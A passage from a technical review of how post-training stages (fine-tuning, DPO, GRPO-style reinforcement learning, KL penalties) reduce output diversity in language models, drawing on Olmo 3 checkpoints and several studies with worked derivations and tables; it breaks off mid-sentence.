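GSM8K provides the clearest evidence that reinforcement learning narrowed the outputs. In the Instruct line, this stage removed 37% of the base model's diversity. DPO had just added 21%, so the two stages together produced a net loss of 16%. Diversity among correct responses fell by almost half during reinforcement learning, from 0.137 to 0.074. Accuracy rose only from 77% to 80%, so the disappearance of wrong answers can't explain a drop that large.

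The 93% of diversity that RL-Zero kept is weak evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless on its own. Most of these runs taught the model very little, and a model that has hardly changed will keep its diversity. On GSM8K, the RL-Zero models solved between 50% and 61% of problems in one attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for Think.

One of the longer runs, trained on code, raised single-attempt accuracy on HumanEval from 1.6% to 66.5%, and diversity over all responses rose slightly. Among correct programs, embedding diversity fell from 0.123 to 0.071, but structural diversity barely changed (0.590 to 0.576). So reinforcement learning can teach a task without much loss of overall variety, at least in this one run. Whether it narrowed the correct solutions depends on the measure of diversity.

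Instruct fine-tuning started from the fine-tuned Think model, which had already lost 62% of the base model's diversity, and raised diversity by 24 percentage points. The study suggests that the wider range of sources helped, and it advises developers to avoid distilling from only one or two teachers. This advice is plausible but untested, because no Instruct model was trained directly from the base model. As the study acknowledges, retraining a collapsed model on different data might restore some diversity even if the data came from few sources.

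### Fewer wrong answers or fewer right ones

Since the Olmo 3 comparison scored correct responses separately, dividing the fall in their diversity by the fall among all responses shows how much of the loss is real narrowing. For the base model and the final Instruct model, the figures are:

| Task | Diversity, all responses | Diversity, correct responses | Share that is real narrowing |
|---|---|---|---|
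| HumanEval | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |
| MATH-Geometry | 0.198 → 0.101 | 0.145 → 0.087 | 60% |
| MBPP (short Python tasks) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
| MATH-Algebra | 0.146 → 0.057 | 0.119 → 0.057 | 70% |
| IFEval (formatting instructions) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |

*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* states somewhat lower shares, including the 83% given earlier for IFEval and 57% to 64% for maths. The gap matters for MBPP, where the paper's text gives 38%. Measurements of program structure support the higher figure, since structural diversity among correct MBPP programs fell from 0.93 to 0.69, while on HumanEval it stayed at 0.59.

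These shares are rough. Like PCMD, the correct-only score excludes problems with fewer than two correct responses, so for the base model it probably covers easier problems.

Narrowing among correct answers limits how much majority voting helps. On GSM8K, voting over 16 responses added 24 percentage points to the base model's accuracy and 0.4 to Think's, but Think had little room to improve. A fairer comparison is between an RL-Zero model and Think with its reasoning turned off, which both got about 49% on MATH-Algebra. The RL-Zero model's correct answers were twice as diverse as Think's, and voting added 15 points to its accuracy, compared with 7 for Think.

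### Turning off the reasoning

Think models reason at length before they answer, which might itself push them towards the same answer each time. The Olmo 3 paper tested this by starting each response with an empty reasoning block, so that the model answered directly. Accuracy fell by 18 points on GSM8K and 32 on HumanEval. Diversity in maths did not recover, which suggests that the narrowing is in the model's weights and that switching to direct answers won't undo it.

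*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* goes further and states that diversity did not recover on any task. Its scores for summaries contradict this. With reasoning turned off, the final Think model's diversity rose from 0.091 to 0.220 on CNN/DailyMail and from 0.161 to 0.323 on TL;DR, a set of Reddit posts. The TL;DR score is close to the base model's 0.353. The summaries also got much worse. On CNN/DailyMail, a judge model preferred them to the reference summary 50% of the time, down from 98%. The added diversity may simply be variety among bad summaries, but nobody measured the diversity of good and bad summaries separately.

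The models had also never trained with an empty reasoning block, so this condition is unnatural for them. The scores still cover only the final answers, not the reasoning.

### Whether fine-tuning creates the narrowing or reveals it

Other studies also find that much of the change comes early. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked 105 models 96 questions such as "Name a tree" and scored how surprising each model's answers were, given the other models' answers. The base version of Olmo 3.1 32B scored 5.88 bits. Its score fell to 2.44 after fine-tuning, then only to 2.18 and 2.15 after the two later stages. Each bit lost means that the other models are, on average, twice as likely to give the same answer. Two smaller models from the same developer followed the same pattern. The score measures agreement with other models, which can rise even if a model's own answers stay varied. The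 base models also again received raw text.

The stage that narrows outputs most can change with model size. *Beyond Surface Alignment* measured the branching factor, roughly the number of plausible next tokens, while Olmo 2 models wrote stories. In the 7-billion-parameter model, fine-tuning reduced it by 42.3% and DPO by 20.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, DPO reduced it more, by 25.6% compared with 14.9% for fine-tuning. In a separate pipeline that included PPO and came from outside the Allen Institute, which develops Olmo, the largest drop occurred at fine-tuning, as in the 7-billion-parameter model.

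In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) argue that fine-tuning mostly brings out preferences that the base model already has. They fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 general examples plus 30 metaphors, none about the five test topics. They then asked the model for 100 metaphors about each topic. For time, nostalgia, doubt and language, the model favoured a single image per topic, one that no training metaphor had used. Its images for hope were more varied.

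Fortier and colleagues next added one metaphor per topic to the training data. When the added metaphor used the model's existing favourite image, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of the metaphors the model then wrote. When it used the model's sixth most common image, that image appeared in 1% to 12%. Food images, such as time as a sandwich, did not carry over at all. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning data can amplify a preference but not introduce one.

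That conclusion is too strong for their results. The model did learn the sandwich metaphor when they repeated it five to seven times, and seven copies are a small share of about a thousand examples. The experiment does show that a model picks up a familiar idea from far fewer examples than an unfamiliar one.

The advice to use more teachers may therefore help little if the base model and every teacher already favour the same answer. A more direct approach is to give the model several good answers to the same prompt. *When Reasoning Narrows the Move* (2026) tried this with board games. Ordinary fine-tuning made the model settle too early on a single move, and training on several optimal moves per position partly prevented this at comparable performance. The result is encouraging, but the games were small and deterministic, so it doesn't show that the method would work for essays or stories.

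### Elias in the lighthouse

A developer with access to the training data can also start from a repeated output and search the data for its source. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, collected 20,000 stories from Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GPT-5.4-Mini and a 7-billion-parameter Olmo reasoning model. The prompts asked for a story and specified nothing else. At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. A lighthouse appeared in 51.2%, a keeper in 48.1% and a character called Elias in 26.5%.

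People do not write like this. "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent in the models' stories as in a collection of 2,700 contemporary novels. The 11 words were also rare in Olmo 3's pretraining data, so Hamilton and Mimno searched its post-training data, where they found 78,958 stories. Under 4% contained any of the words, but the rate differed by stage:

| Stage | Stories in the data | Stories with at least one of the 11 words | Rate |
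|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 68,674 | 2,092 | 3.0% |
| DPO | 6,876 | 548 | 8.0% |
| Reinforcement learning | 3,408 | 370 | 10.9% |

Hamilton and Mimno identify preference data as the likely source, and suggest that small datasets may have a disproportionate effect when combined with powerful alignment algorithms. The rates fit that explanation, but the raw counts don't clearly favour it, since the fine-tuning data contains more than twice as many of these stories as the other two stages combined. The rates also don't explain why a pattern found in at most a tenth of the training stories takes over most of the output. Hamilton and Mimno speculate that training steers models away from copyrighted characters and adult content, which are both common in the other stories, but they leave that question open.

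They also sampled stories only from the finished Olmo model. Running the same five prompts on the earlier checkpoints would show at which stage the lighthouse starts to appear. Removing the 548 stories from the preference data and repeating DPO would test whether they contribute to it. In the Olmo 3 comparison, story diversity fell mostly during fine-tuning, which seems to conflict with a preference-data explanation. Both could be right if fine-tuning narrows the range of stories and preference tuning then makes one of them dominant.

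### Theme, emotion and style

Li and colleagues studied how stories read from sentence to sentence. They cut human-written stories off partway and had four checkpoints of a 32-billion-parameter Olmo model continue them, five times for each opening. The stories came from *The New Yorker* (3,023), a writing workshop (230) and a public website (100).

For theme, they measured how much the size of the jump in meaning varies from one sentence to the next. A writer who lingers on a subject and then changes it abruptly scores high. For emotion, a classifier labelled each sentence. For style, they used embeddings designed to ignore content. These are the *New Yorker* results:

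| Measure | Human | Base | SFT | DPO | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unevenness of jumps in meaning | 0.104 | 0.096 | 0.089 | 0.081 | 0.081 |
| Sentences showing conflict | 20% | 47% | 11% | 8% | 8% |
| Sentences showing surprise or curiosity | 21% | 33% | 26% | 14% | 13% |
| Neutral sentences | 29% | 13% | 35% | 43% | 45% |
| Variance in style across stories (human = 1) | 1 | 6.03 | 0.84 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
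| Variance in style among continuations of one opening (base = 1) | – | 1 | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.43 |

Reinforcement learning changed almost nothing here, and the values in the last two rows rose slightly. The base model also differed from human writers, with more than twice as much conflict in its stories. Training then reduced conflict to below the human level.

The last row is the closest measure of mode collapse, because it compares responses to the same prompt. Its largest drop comes at DPO, whereas story diversity in the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models dropped most at fine-tuning. Both results can be true, since the two studies differ in model size, task and measure, but they are a reason not to assume that DPO or fine-tuning always causes dull fiction.

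The final model also adapted less to the story it was continuing. In the human stories, the share of sentences showing conflict, surprise or curiosity differed by 17.8 percentage points between the collections with the highest and lowest shares. In the final model's continuations, the gap was 3.3 points. The share fell most for *New Yorker* stories because it was highest in the human versions.

Theme and emotion changed in the same direction between the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 3, but without intermediate checkpoints, this comparison can't show which stage caused the change. Li and colleagues did not ask readers whether the flatter continuations were worse.

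### Where to apply a remedy

If reinforcement learning had caused no loss of diversity in Olmo 3 Instruct, the final model would have kept 39% of the base model's diversity instead of 34%, averaged over the 15 tasks. On GSM8K, it would have kept 82% instead of 45%. Preventing loss at this stage would not have helped the average Think model, because reinforcement learning did not reduce its diversity.

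Reinforcement learning is therefore one of several causes, and it matters most on tasks where a checker rewards the answers and the model can already succeed in more than one way. For stories and general conversation, the published checkpoints give more reason to look first at the fine-tuning examples or the preference pairs. A remedy during reinforcement learning could still help if it restores variety, but it can only work with answers that the model is still likely enough to sample after the earlier stages.

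Comparing checkpoints shows when diversity fell but not why. Before redesigning a stage, a developer can rerun it from the same starting checkpoint with one thing changed, such as the data or the reward, and measure diversity again.

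## Why group-relative training favours answers that are already likely

A right-or-wrong reward is the same for every correct answer, so a policy that always gives one correct answer scores as well as one that spreads its probability evenly over fifty. The objective therefore neither favours collapse nor prevents it. Lochab and colleagues show how GRPO's sampling makes training favour answers that are already likely.

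### How a small lead grows

Suppose a policy chooses from a fixed list of answers, where an "answer" can also stand for a group of responses that use the same method. Each answer has a score, called a logit, which training adjusts. The probability of an answer is proportional to the exponential of its logit.

A correct answer with probability $p_i$ appears on average $Gp_i$ times in a group of $G$ rollouts. Each appearance raises the answer's logit by $\eta A^+$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $A^+$ is the advantage that all correct rollouts in the group share. (Raising one answer's logit also lowers the others slightly, but in GRPO these side effects cancel because the advantages in a group sum to zero.) The expected rise is therefore $\eta A^+Gp_i$, which is larger for answers that are already more likely.

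Third, the gap compounds. The logarithm of the ratio between two answers' probabilities is the difference between their logits, so for two correct answers

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\Delta\log\frac{p_1}{p_2}\right]=\eta A^+G\,(p_1-p_2)$$

If the first answer is more likely, its lead grows, and the wider gap makes the next expected change larger. Averaging over the group instead of summing removes the factor $G$ but not the gap.

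Fourth, an answer whose probability is far below $1/G$ almost never appears in a group. It then gets no reinforcement, however good it is.

Suppose a group has 16 rollouts and the prompt has three correct answers with probabilities 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. The last row of the table shows a much rarer answer for comparison.

| Probability of the answer | Expected appearances in 16 rollouts | Groups in which it never appears |
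|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 4.8 | 0.3% |
| 0.15 | 2.4 | 7% |
| 0.05 | 0.8 | 44% |
| 0.005 | 0.08 | 92% |

Half of the rollouts are correct on average, so $A^+$ is about 1. If each appearance raises an answer's logit by 0.01, the first answer's logit rises by 0.048 per update and the third's by 0.008. The odds of the first against the third start at six to one and grow by about 4% with each update.

Lochab and colleagues compare this to Pólya's urn, in which someone draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. The effect is stronger under GRPO, because the leading correct answer's share of the total probability of correct answers grows on average. In the classic urn, the expected share of each colour never changes, and the urn usually settles on a random mixture.

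A rare answer can still recover after it declines, so they go too far in calling its loss irreversible. An answer with probability 0.005 still appears in about one group in 13, and training reinforces it each time it is correct in a group with some failures. Recovery becomes unlikely because training reinforces more common answers much more often in the meantime.

### How far it goes before the signal stops

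The derivation treats the advantage as a constant, but it shrinks as the policy improves. If $C$ of the $G$ rollouts are correct, $A^+=\sqrt{(G-C)/C}$, and the combined push on all the correct rollouts is

$$C A^+=\sqrt{C(G-C)}$$

In a group of 16, the normalised advantages of the correct rollouts sum to 8 when half the rollouts are correct, 3.9 when 15 are correct, and 0 when all 16 are. The pull towards the leading answer is therefore strongest on prompts that the policy solves about half the time. At 99% accuracy, 85% of groups contain no failures and so provide no learning signal.

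This undermines one of Lochab and colleagues' supporting arguments. They argue that a policy that spreads all its probability evenly over the correct answers must become uneven, because the answers will not appear equally often in a finite group. But such a policy always answers correctly, so every advantage is zero and the unequal counts have no effect. They make an even split unstable only while the policy still gives some wrong answers.

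When the narrowing stops depends on how many updates the policy needs to become accurate. Suppose the updates are small and there is no sampling noise. Let $w_i$ be the exponential of an answer's logit, scaled so that it starts equal to the answer's probability. At each update, $1/w_i$ falls by one shared amount for every correct answer and rises by another for every wrong answer, while the sum of the logits stays fixed. These rules determine how the total probability of the correct answers is divided among them at any level of accuracy. Dividing by the standard deviation changes how fast the policy moves but not the path it follows.

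The next table applies them to the three correct answers above, once with the remaining 50% of probability spread over ten wrong answers and once with all of it on a single wrong answer.

| Accuracy | Split among correct answers, ten wrong answers (%) | PCMD | Split among correct answers, one wrong answer (%) | PCMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (start) | 60/30/10 | 0.54 | 60/30/10 | 0.54 |
| 90% | 90/8/2 | 0.18 | 74/20/5 | 0.40 |
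| 99% | 99/1/0.2 | 0.02 | 88/9/2 | 0.21 |

Ten rare mistakes take longer to unlearn than one common mistake, because each rare mistake seldom appears in a group. During that time, training keeps reinforcing the correct answers, especially the most likely one. The training signal fades as the mistakes disappear, which limits collapse in a finite run, but with ten rare mistakes very little variety is left by then. With unlimited training, the probability of the most likely correct answer would approach 1, ever more slowly.

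The one-mistake case also shows why it is necessary to track both a rare answer's probability and its share of the correct probability. As accuracy rises from 50% to 70%, the third answer's probability increases from 5% to 5.6%, because it gains some of the probability the wrong answer loses. Its share of the correct probability falls from 10% to 8%, a narrowing that someone tracking only the answer's probability would not yet see.

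Gaining the last few points of accuracy can remove much of the variety in a model's answers. With ten wrong answers, raising accuracy from 90% to 99% cuts the second answer's share from 8% to 1%. This may help explain two findings. According to Lochab and colleagues, Plyusov and co-authors found that easy prompts cause the strongest concentration. Yuan and co-authors link the loss of diversity to continued training on problems that the model has already mastered. Each update on an easy prompt has a weaker effect, but it removes variety when there is little accuracy left to gain.

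### What random sampling adds

The change from a single group can differ a lot from the expected change. If two answers have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.15, the less likely one appears more often in about 13% of groups of 16, and the updates from those groups narrow the gap. Early in training, several such groups in a row can make a different answer the most likely, so two training runs from the same checkpoint may settle on different answers.

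When two correct answers are equally likely, the expected change in their ratio is zero, but the actual change is $\eta A^+(N_1-N_2)$, where $N_1$ and $N_2$ are how many times each answer appears. These counts are seldom equal, so chance gives one answer a small lead, which the feedback then enlarges.

Lochab and colleagues tested this with a policy small enough to observe completely. It chooses among 20 tokens, three of them correct, and trains for 300 steps. They tried three starting ratios among the correct tokens, with five random seeds each.

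| Starting ratio | Which answer won | Final entropy among correct answers (share of maximum) |
|---|---|---|
| 4 : 2 : 1 | The first, in all five runs | 16% |
| 1.5 : 1.2 : 1 | The first, in all five runs | 32% |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | The first in three runs, each of the others in one | Not given as a number, but one answer dominated every run |

An entropy of 16% means the leading answer has roughly 96% of the probability on correct answers, and 32% means it has about 90%. Total accuracy stayed high throughout. The experiment confirms that an uneven start makes it predictable which answer will win, but collapse can happen without one. As in the calculation above, the other correct answers had not quite disappeared after 300 steps.

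Larger groups help because each answer's share of the rollouts tends to be closer to its probability, so chance creates smaller leads. They also include rare answers more often. With 64 rollouts instead of 16, an answer with probability 0.05 is absent from 4% of groups instead of 44%. But an answer with probability 0.005 is still absent from 73%, and the update still favours the most likely answer on average.

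### The same pull without any sampling

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, isolate that expected pull. Their policy also chooses from a list, but it follows the exact gradient of the expected reward in continuous time, which removes sampling noise altogether. If $a_i$ is the reward of outcome $i$ minus the policy's current average reward, then

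$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_ia_i-p_ja_j$$

With a right-or-wrong reward, every correct outcome has $a_i=1-Z$, where $Z$ is the policy's total probability of being correct, so the rate becomes $(1-Z)(p_i-p_j)$. This is Lochab and colleagues' result with the advantage written out as $1-Z$, which shrinks as the policy becomes more likely to be correct. It also means that no group size would remove the pull towards answers that are already likely.

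If two outcomes have equal rewards but different probabilities, the gap between their probabilities still grows, so the theorem does not support the abstract's description of the log-ratio as evolving linearly with the difference in reward. The explanation after the theorem also overstates the result by describing exponential growth and a point of no return, since the growth is exponential only while the advantage does not shrink.

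The equation is more general than Lochab and colleagues' because it allows unequal rewards, such as those from a preference model. Suppose the average reward is 0.4. A common answer has probability 0.30 and reward 0.8, and a better but rare answer has probability 0.05 and reward 1. Their signals are $0.30\times0.4=0.12$ and $0.05\times0.6=0.03$, so the worse answer becomes more likely relative to the better one.

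Under the exact equation, the common answer's lead would not last. As its probability approaches 1, the average reward approaches 0.8 and the common answer's advantage approaches zero, while the better answer still has an advantage of 0.2 and would eventually catch up. But a real run with 16 rollouts per group may stop sampling the better answer long before then. When rewards are unequal, permanent collapse therefore depends on finite sampling, which Sinha and colleagues' analysis leaves out.

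A grid experiment illustrates the equal-reward case. Two destinations give the same reward, and a policy can reach one by 35 paths and the other by seven. GRPO found both early in training, but by the end nearly all its samples went to the destination with 35 paths. The run included an entropy bonus, which itself favours the destination with more paths. The bonus can't fully explain the result, because a policy that used all 42 paths equally would still go to the other destination one time in six.

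A similar head start could occur in language models. A final answer that many different derivations lead to starts with a higher probability than one that needs a particular trick, even if the checker rewards them equally. To offset this head start, Lochab and colleagues propose UCPO, and Sinha and colleagues propose inverse probability scaling.

### Strategies that share parameters

In the simple model, each prompt has its own logits and trains for hundreds of steps. But in Lochab and colleagues' language-model experiments, each of 10,000 maths problems came up only twice, with eight rollouts each time. Two updates on one problem are too few for the loop to complete. If the loop operates in such a run, it must act on habits the model applies to many problems, such as a preference for solving geometry with coordinates.

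*All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (Huang, Xu and Li, 2026) builds this sharing into its theory. For each rollout $\tau_i$, the gradient $U_i=\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(\tau_i)$ is the direction in which to move the model's parameters to make that rollout more likely. Reinforcing rollout $j$ also makes rollout $i$ more likely if the product $K_{ij}=U_i^\top U_j$ is positive, and makes it less likely if the product is negative.

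The paper defines a *strategy* using only these interactions. Two rollouts are neighbours if $K_{ij}$ is positive and if their interactions with every other rollout examined differ by no more than a small fraction of the largest interaction. Rollouts with exactly the same neighbours form one strategy.

This definition doesn't refer to meaning, so Huang and colleagues checked it against recognisable solution methods. They had DeepSeek-V4-Pro sort correct MATH-500 solutions by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by method. Solutions that used the same method reinforced one another much more strongly than solutions that used different methods, which interacted weakly or negatively. A negative interaction means that training on one method directly suppresses the other.

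Under this theory, how quickly a strategy becomes more likely on one problem depends on its interactions with rollouts from all the training problems. A general method such as brute-force calculation benefits from its successes on other problems, while a correct but specialised method can become less likely because it seldom helps elsewhere. This could plausibly explain how a model comes to use fewer strategies on a problem it has practised only twice.

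### A theorem about concentration

The first of Huang and colleagues' two main theorems covers GRPO, DAPO and GSPO, a variant that clips probability ratios for whole responses instead of single tokens. After an initial period, a single strategy holds nearly all the probability for any test prompt, and with high probability this remains true until about step $1/\eta$.

The theorem assumes large training and test sets from the same distribution, a fresh set of samples for every update, and accuracy that stays strictly between 0 and 1. It also needs a particular ordering of sizes,

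$$\eta\ll\varepsilon_{\text{clip}}<1\ll|\tau|\ll\frac{1}{\eta}\ll|\tau|^3$$

where $|\tau|$ is the length of a response in tokens and $\varepsilon_{\text{clip}}$ is the clipping limit. A learning rate of one in a million and responses of 1,000 tokens satisfy this. The initial period would then last far fewer than 1,000 steps, which is within reach of an ordinary run.

The proof allows only for small effects of clipping and, like the simpler derivations, treats the advantages as fixed while the strategies' probabilities change. But a group's average reward depends on those probabilities, so the advantages shrink as the policy improves, which could stop the concentration partway. The theorem is therefore better evidence for the direction of the drift than for how far it goes.

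### Whether narrowing makes accuracy fall

Lochab and colleagues' toy policy stays accurate after it collapses. Huang and colleagues describe a worse outcome, in which accuracy rises for a while and then drops abruptly. They observed late drops in accuracy in Qwen and Phi models trained with GRPO, DAPO and GSPO, and with GRPO plus either of two penalties on drift from the reference model.

Their second theorem is meant to explain the fall by showing that an accurate model needs a minimum number of strategies. If a test has $N$ questions, each with at least $m$ strategies at the start, and the model's accuracy is $P$, the number of usable strategies across the whole test must be at least

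$$\frac{2\rho m}{(1+\rho)^2}\,N^{P-\gamma}$$

up to a factor close to 1. Here $\rho$ is the smallest starting probability of any strategy, and $\gamma$ limits how often a strategy for one question can lead to the correct answer to another. The theorem assumes that $\gamma$ is small, which requires a varied set of answers. Huang and colleagues argue that training reduces the number of strategies until it falls below this minimum, at which point the model can't sustain its accuracy.

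Together, the two theorems don't show that accuracy has to fall. Huang and colleagues prove the second by assuming that the policy hardly moves from its starting point during roughly the first $|\tau|$ steps, but under the first theorem, the policy shifts nearly all its probability to one strategy in that period. The contradiction between the theorems may come from these incompatible premises.

The minimum is also too low to rule out a collapsed policy. On a test of 30 questions with four equally likely strategies each ($m=4$, $\rho=0.25$) and $\gamma=0$, the formula requires about seven strategies across the test at 50% accuracy. A policy that keeps only one strategy per question has 30, which is enough unless accuracy is above 93%. Huang and colleagues report that every model they tested, from 1.7 to 72 billion parameters, satisfies the bound, but a fully collapsed model usually could too.

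Concentration and high accuracy can coexist, as they did in GPT-5.6 Sol's graph colourings on ModeBench. Huang and colleagues report another exception on GPQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, where strategies can concentrate without a fall in accuracy. They attribute this to the four answer options, which make $\gamma$ close to 1.

The experiments give some evidence of a link between a shrinking range of strategies and failure late in training. In the reported runs, accuracy remained stable under Mesh Learning, the researchers' method for keeping several strategies in training. The method may have worked by preserving strategies, or its extra loss term may have steadied the updates in some other way.

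### A warning index

Tracking strategies during a run would be expensive, since each gradient $U_i$ is as large as the model. Huang and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the Mirrored Entanglement Index (MEI). It uses $v_i$, the gradient of a rollout's log-probability with respect to the model's output logits:

$$\text{MEI}=\frac{\big\|\sum_{i=1}^{G} v_i\big\|^2}{\sum_{i=1}^{G}\|v_i\|^2}$$

The index is 1 if the rollouts' gradients are unrelated and equals the group size if they are identical. The researchers measured it on two Qwen models before reinforcement learning and set the alarm threshold at 1.013, three standard deviations above normal. In the GRPO run they show, the index exceeded this threshold early in training, well before its final surge and the drop in accuracy.

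An alarm at 1.013 is very sensitive, because for 16 rollouts with gradients of equal length it corresponds to an average cosine similarity of just 0.0009. A crossing can therefore show that training has begun to change how rollouts relate to each other, but not how much variety is left or when accuracy might fall. The supporting proof also shows only that when the $v_i$ become nearly equal, the full gradients do too. The full gradients could still converge without the index showing it. A developer using a different model would need to set a new threshold and should still measure the diversity of correct answers directly.

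### Training on problems with several answers

d'Aliberti and colleagues tested this more directly by training Qwen2.5-3B on the first difficulty level of each of ModeBench's five domains. They used GRPO, Dr. GRPO (a variant that does not divide by the standard deviation) and MaxRL, another method that learns from right-or-wrong rewards. Each run made eight passes through the training problems with 16 rollouts per prompt, and they repeated every combination with five seeds. They measured PCMD on separate test problems.

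PCMD fell in 14 of the 15 combinations of method and domain. The largest change was in Python, where the model solved 73 of the 128 test prompts in more than one way before training and as few as 22 after Dr. GRPO. Higher accuracy should have made it easier to find several solutions to a prompt, so a drop this large points to real narrowing. The same pattern appeared in models with 0.5 and 1 billion parameters and on harder problems.

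These results fit the theory in two respects. Dr. GRPO narrowed the outputs even though it omits the division by the standard deviation, as expected if that step affects only the speed of narrowing. Diversity also fell on problems the model had never trained on. A loop confined to separate prompts could not have caused this, so the model must have learned a general preference for certain kinds of solution.

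D'Aliberti and colleagues attribute the loss of diversity to the same feedback loop, which they extend mathematically to modes defined by a checker. But comparing PCMD before and after training can't distinguish this loop from other causes of concentration. A sharper test would record each mode's probability before training and check whether the modes that were most likely at the start come to dominate, and by how much at each level of accuracy.

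The results are also more consistent than those from the Olmo 3 checkpoints, where reinforcement learning narrowed the range of answers on some tasks and left others almost unchanged. Some of the difference probably comes from the measure. The amount of learning may also matter, because an answer's small lead has less chance to grow when the policy learns little. Most of the Olmo runs that skipped fine-tuning learned little, whereas the ModeBench models were trained on each problem eight times.

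## Why KL penalties and preference rewards do not prevent narrowing

A KL penalty keeps the policy close to a reference model, which usually gives more varied responses than the trained policy. Whether this protects variety depends on which policy scores best under the penalised objective and whether training reaches that policy in practice.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, let $R(y)$ be the reward of response $y$ and $\beta$ the weight of the penalty. Training maximises

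$$\sum_y \pi(y)R(y)-\beta\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

while the probabilities sum to one. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives a short derivation of the optimum. Adding a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ for the constraint and setting the derivative with respect to $\pi(y)$ to zero gives

$$R(y)-\beta\Big(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}+1\Big)+\lambda=0$$

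and therefore

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{1}{\zeta}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{R(y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

where $\zeta$ makes the probabilities sum to one. The best policy is the reference model reweighted by the exponential of the reward.

GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use this formula to compare two responses. The constant $\zeta$ cancels, leaving

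$$\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}+\frac{R(y_1)-R(y_2)}{\beta}$$

Suppose a preference model gives two drafts of a story scores of 0.80 and 0.75, and the reference model is equally likely to write either. With $\beta=0.01$, the optimal policy is $e^{5}$, or about 148, times as likely to write the first draft as the second. With $\beta=0.001$ and a score gap of 0.1, the ratio exceeds $10^{43}$. Preference scores are graded and seldom tie, so small differences in score can remove nearly all variety.

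GRPO can make this worse because it divides rewards by the group's standard deviation. If that standard deviation is 0.05, a reward gap of 0.05 becomes a gap of 1.

Under a verifiable reward, two correct answers both score 1, so the last term is zero. If the reference model gives one of them 100 times the probability of the other, the optimum does too, whatever the value of $\beta$. Changing $\beta$ only changes the total probability of correct answers. With just those two answers, PCMD is 0.02 both before training and at the optimum.

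The formula also gives the extra reward a rare response needs to become as likely as a common one. To offset a 100-to-1 disadvantage at $\beta=0.01$, it needs $0.01\times\log 100=0.046$ more reward. MARA, the remedy GX-Chen and colleagues propose, adds this kind of bonus to good but unlikely responses.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) states that KL penalties prevent mode collapse, but its proof shows only that every response keeps a probability above zero. A response with a probability of $10^{-43}$ meets that condition, but no one will ever sample it.

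### Why a run can end up narrower than the optimum

For verifiable rewards, the formula implies less narrowing than the title of GX-Chen and colleagues' paper suggests. If the reference model splits its correct answers 60/30/10, the optimum keeps that split. Dymetman (2026) proves in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that as $\beta$ approaches zero, the optimum approaches the reference model with its wrong answers filtered out. A perfectly optimised run with even a tiny penalty would therefore keep all the variety among correct answers.

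In practice, training with a KL penalty can still lose diversity. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to generate 1 or 2 at random, with a reward of 1 for either answer. Across several values of $\beta$ and several random seeds, all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty collapsed to a single number, usually 1, which the untrained model already favoured.

The feedback loop described in the previous section explains this experiment better than the account by GX-Chen and colleagues, who describe collapse as the natural result of solving the training problem correctly. Their account works well for graded rewards, but it doesn't fully explain this result, because the optimum would have kept the untrained model's ratio between the two numbers and would never have favoured 2. The feedback loop enlarges an early lead, so the number that comes to dominate sometimes depends on chance.

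Sinha and colleagues argue that a KL penalty only opposes this pressure and needs careful tuning. Their equation for the growth of a lead shows how weak the opposition can be. A penalty in effect subtracts $\beta\log(p_i/\pi_{\text{ref},i})$ from the reward of answer $i$. In the earlier example, the reference model gives three correct answers probabilities of 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and training has moved them to 0.81, 0.072 and 0.018. At that point, the log-ratio between the first two answers grows at a rate of 0.074 without a penalty and 0.056 with $\beta=0.04$, the weight in *DeepSeekMath*. GRPO's division by the standard deviation more than triples the reward's part of this rate and leaves the penalty's part unchanged.

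The KL penalty would eventually outweigh the reward signal, which fades as accuracy approaches 100%, but by then the policy may hardly ever sample the rarer answers.

Dymetman also points out that a language model may be unable to represent the filtered reference model exactly, so training has to select among imperfect policies. One small example has five possible outputs, three of them valid. One candidate policy is valid 93% of the time and spreads its valid outputs much as the reference model does. Another is valid 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single output. These numbers imply that the concentrated policy scores higher on the objective whenever $\beta$ is below about 0.064, because the five-point gain in accuracy then outweighs the loss of variety.

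The same thing can happen with solution methods. Suppose the reference model uses two methods equally often, and one succeeds 90% of the time and the other 80%. A policy that can learn to avoid the failures within each method would end up using the two methods at a ratio of 9 to 8. If the policy can change only how often it uses each method, their average rewards stay at 0.9 and 0.8, and at $\beta=0.01$ the optimal policy uses the more reliable method about 22,000 times as often as the other. A right-or-wrong reward can therefore act like a graded one when switching methods is easier to learn than avoiding mistakes within them.

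### Annotators' preference for familiar text

With preference rewards, the scores themselves can favour responses that the reference model already finds likely. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this typicality bias. They cite psychological research showing that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process, and they model the reward as

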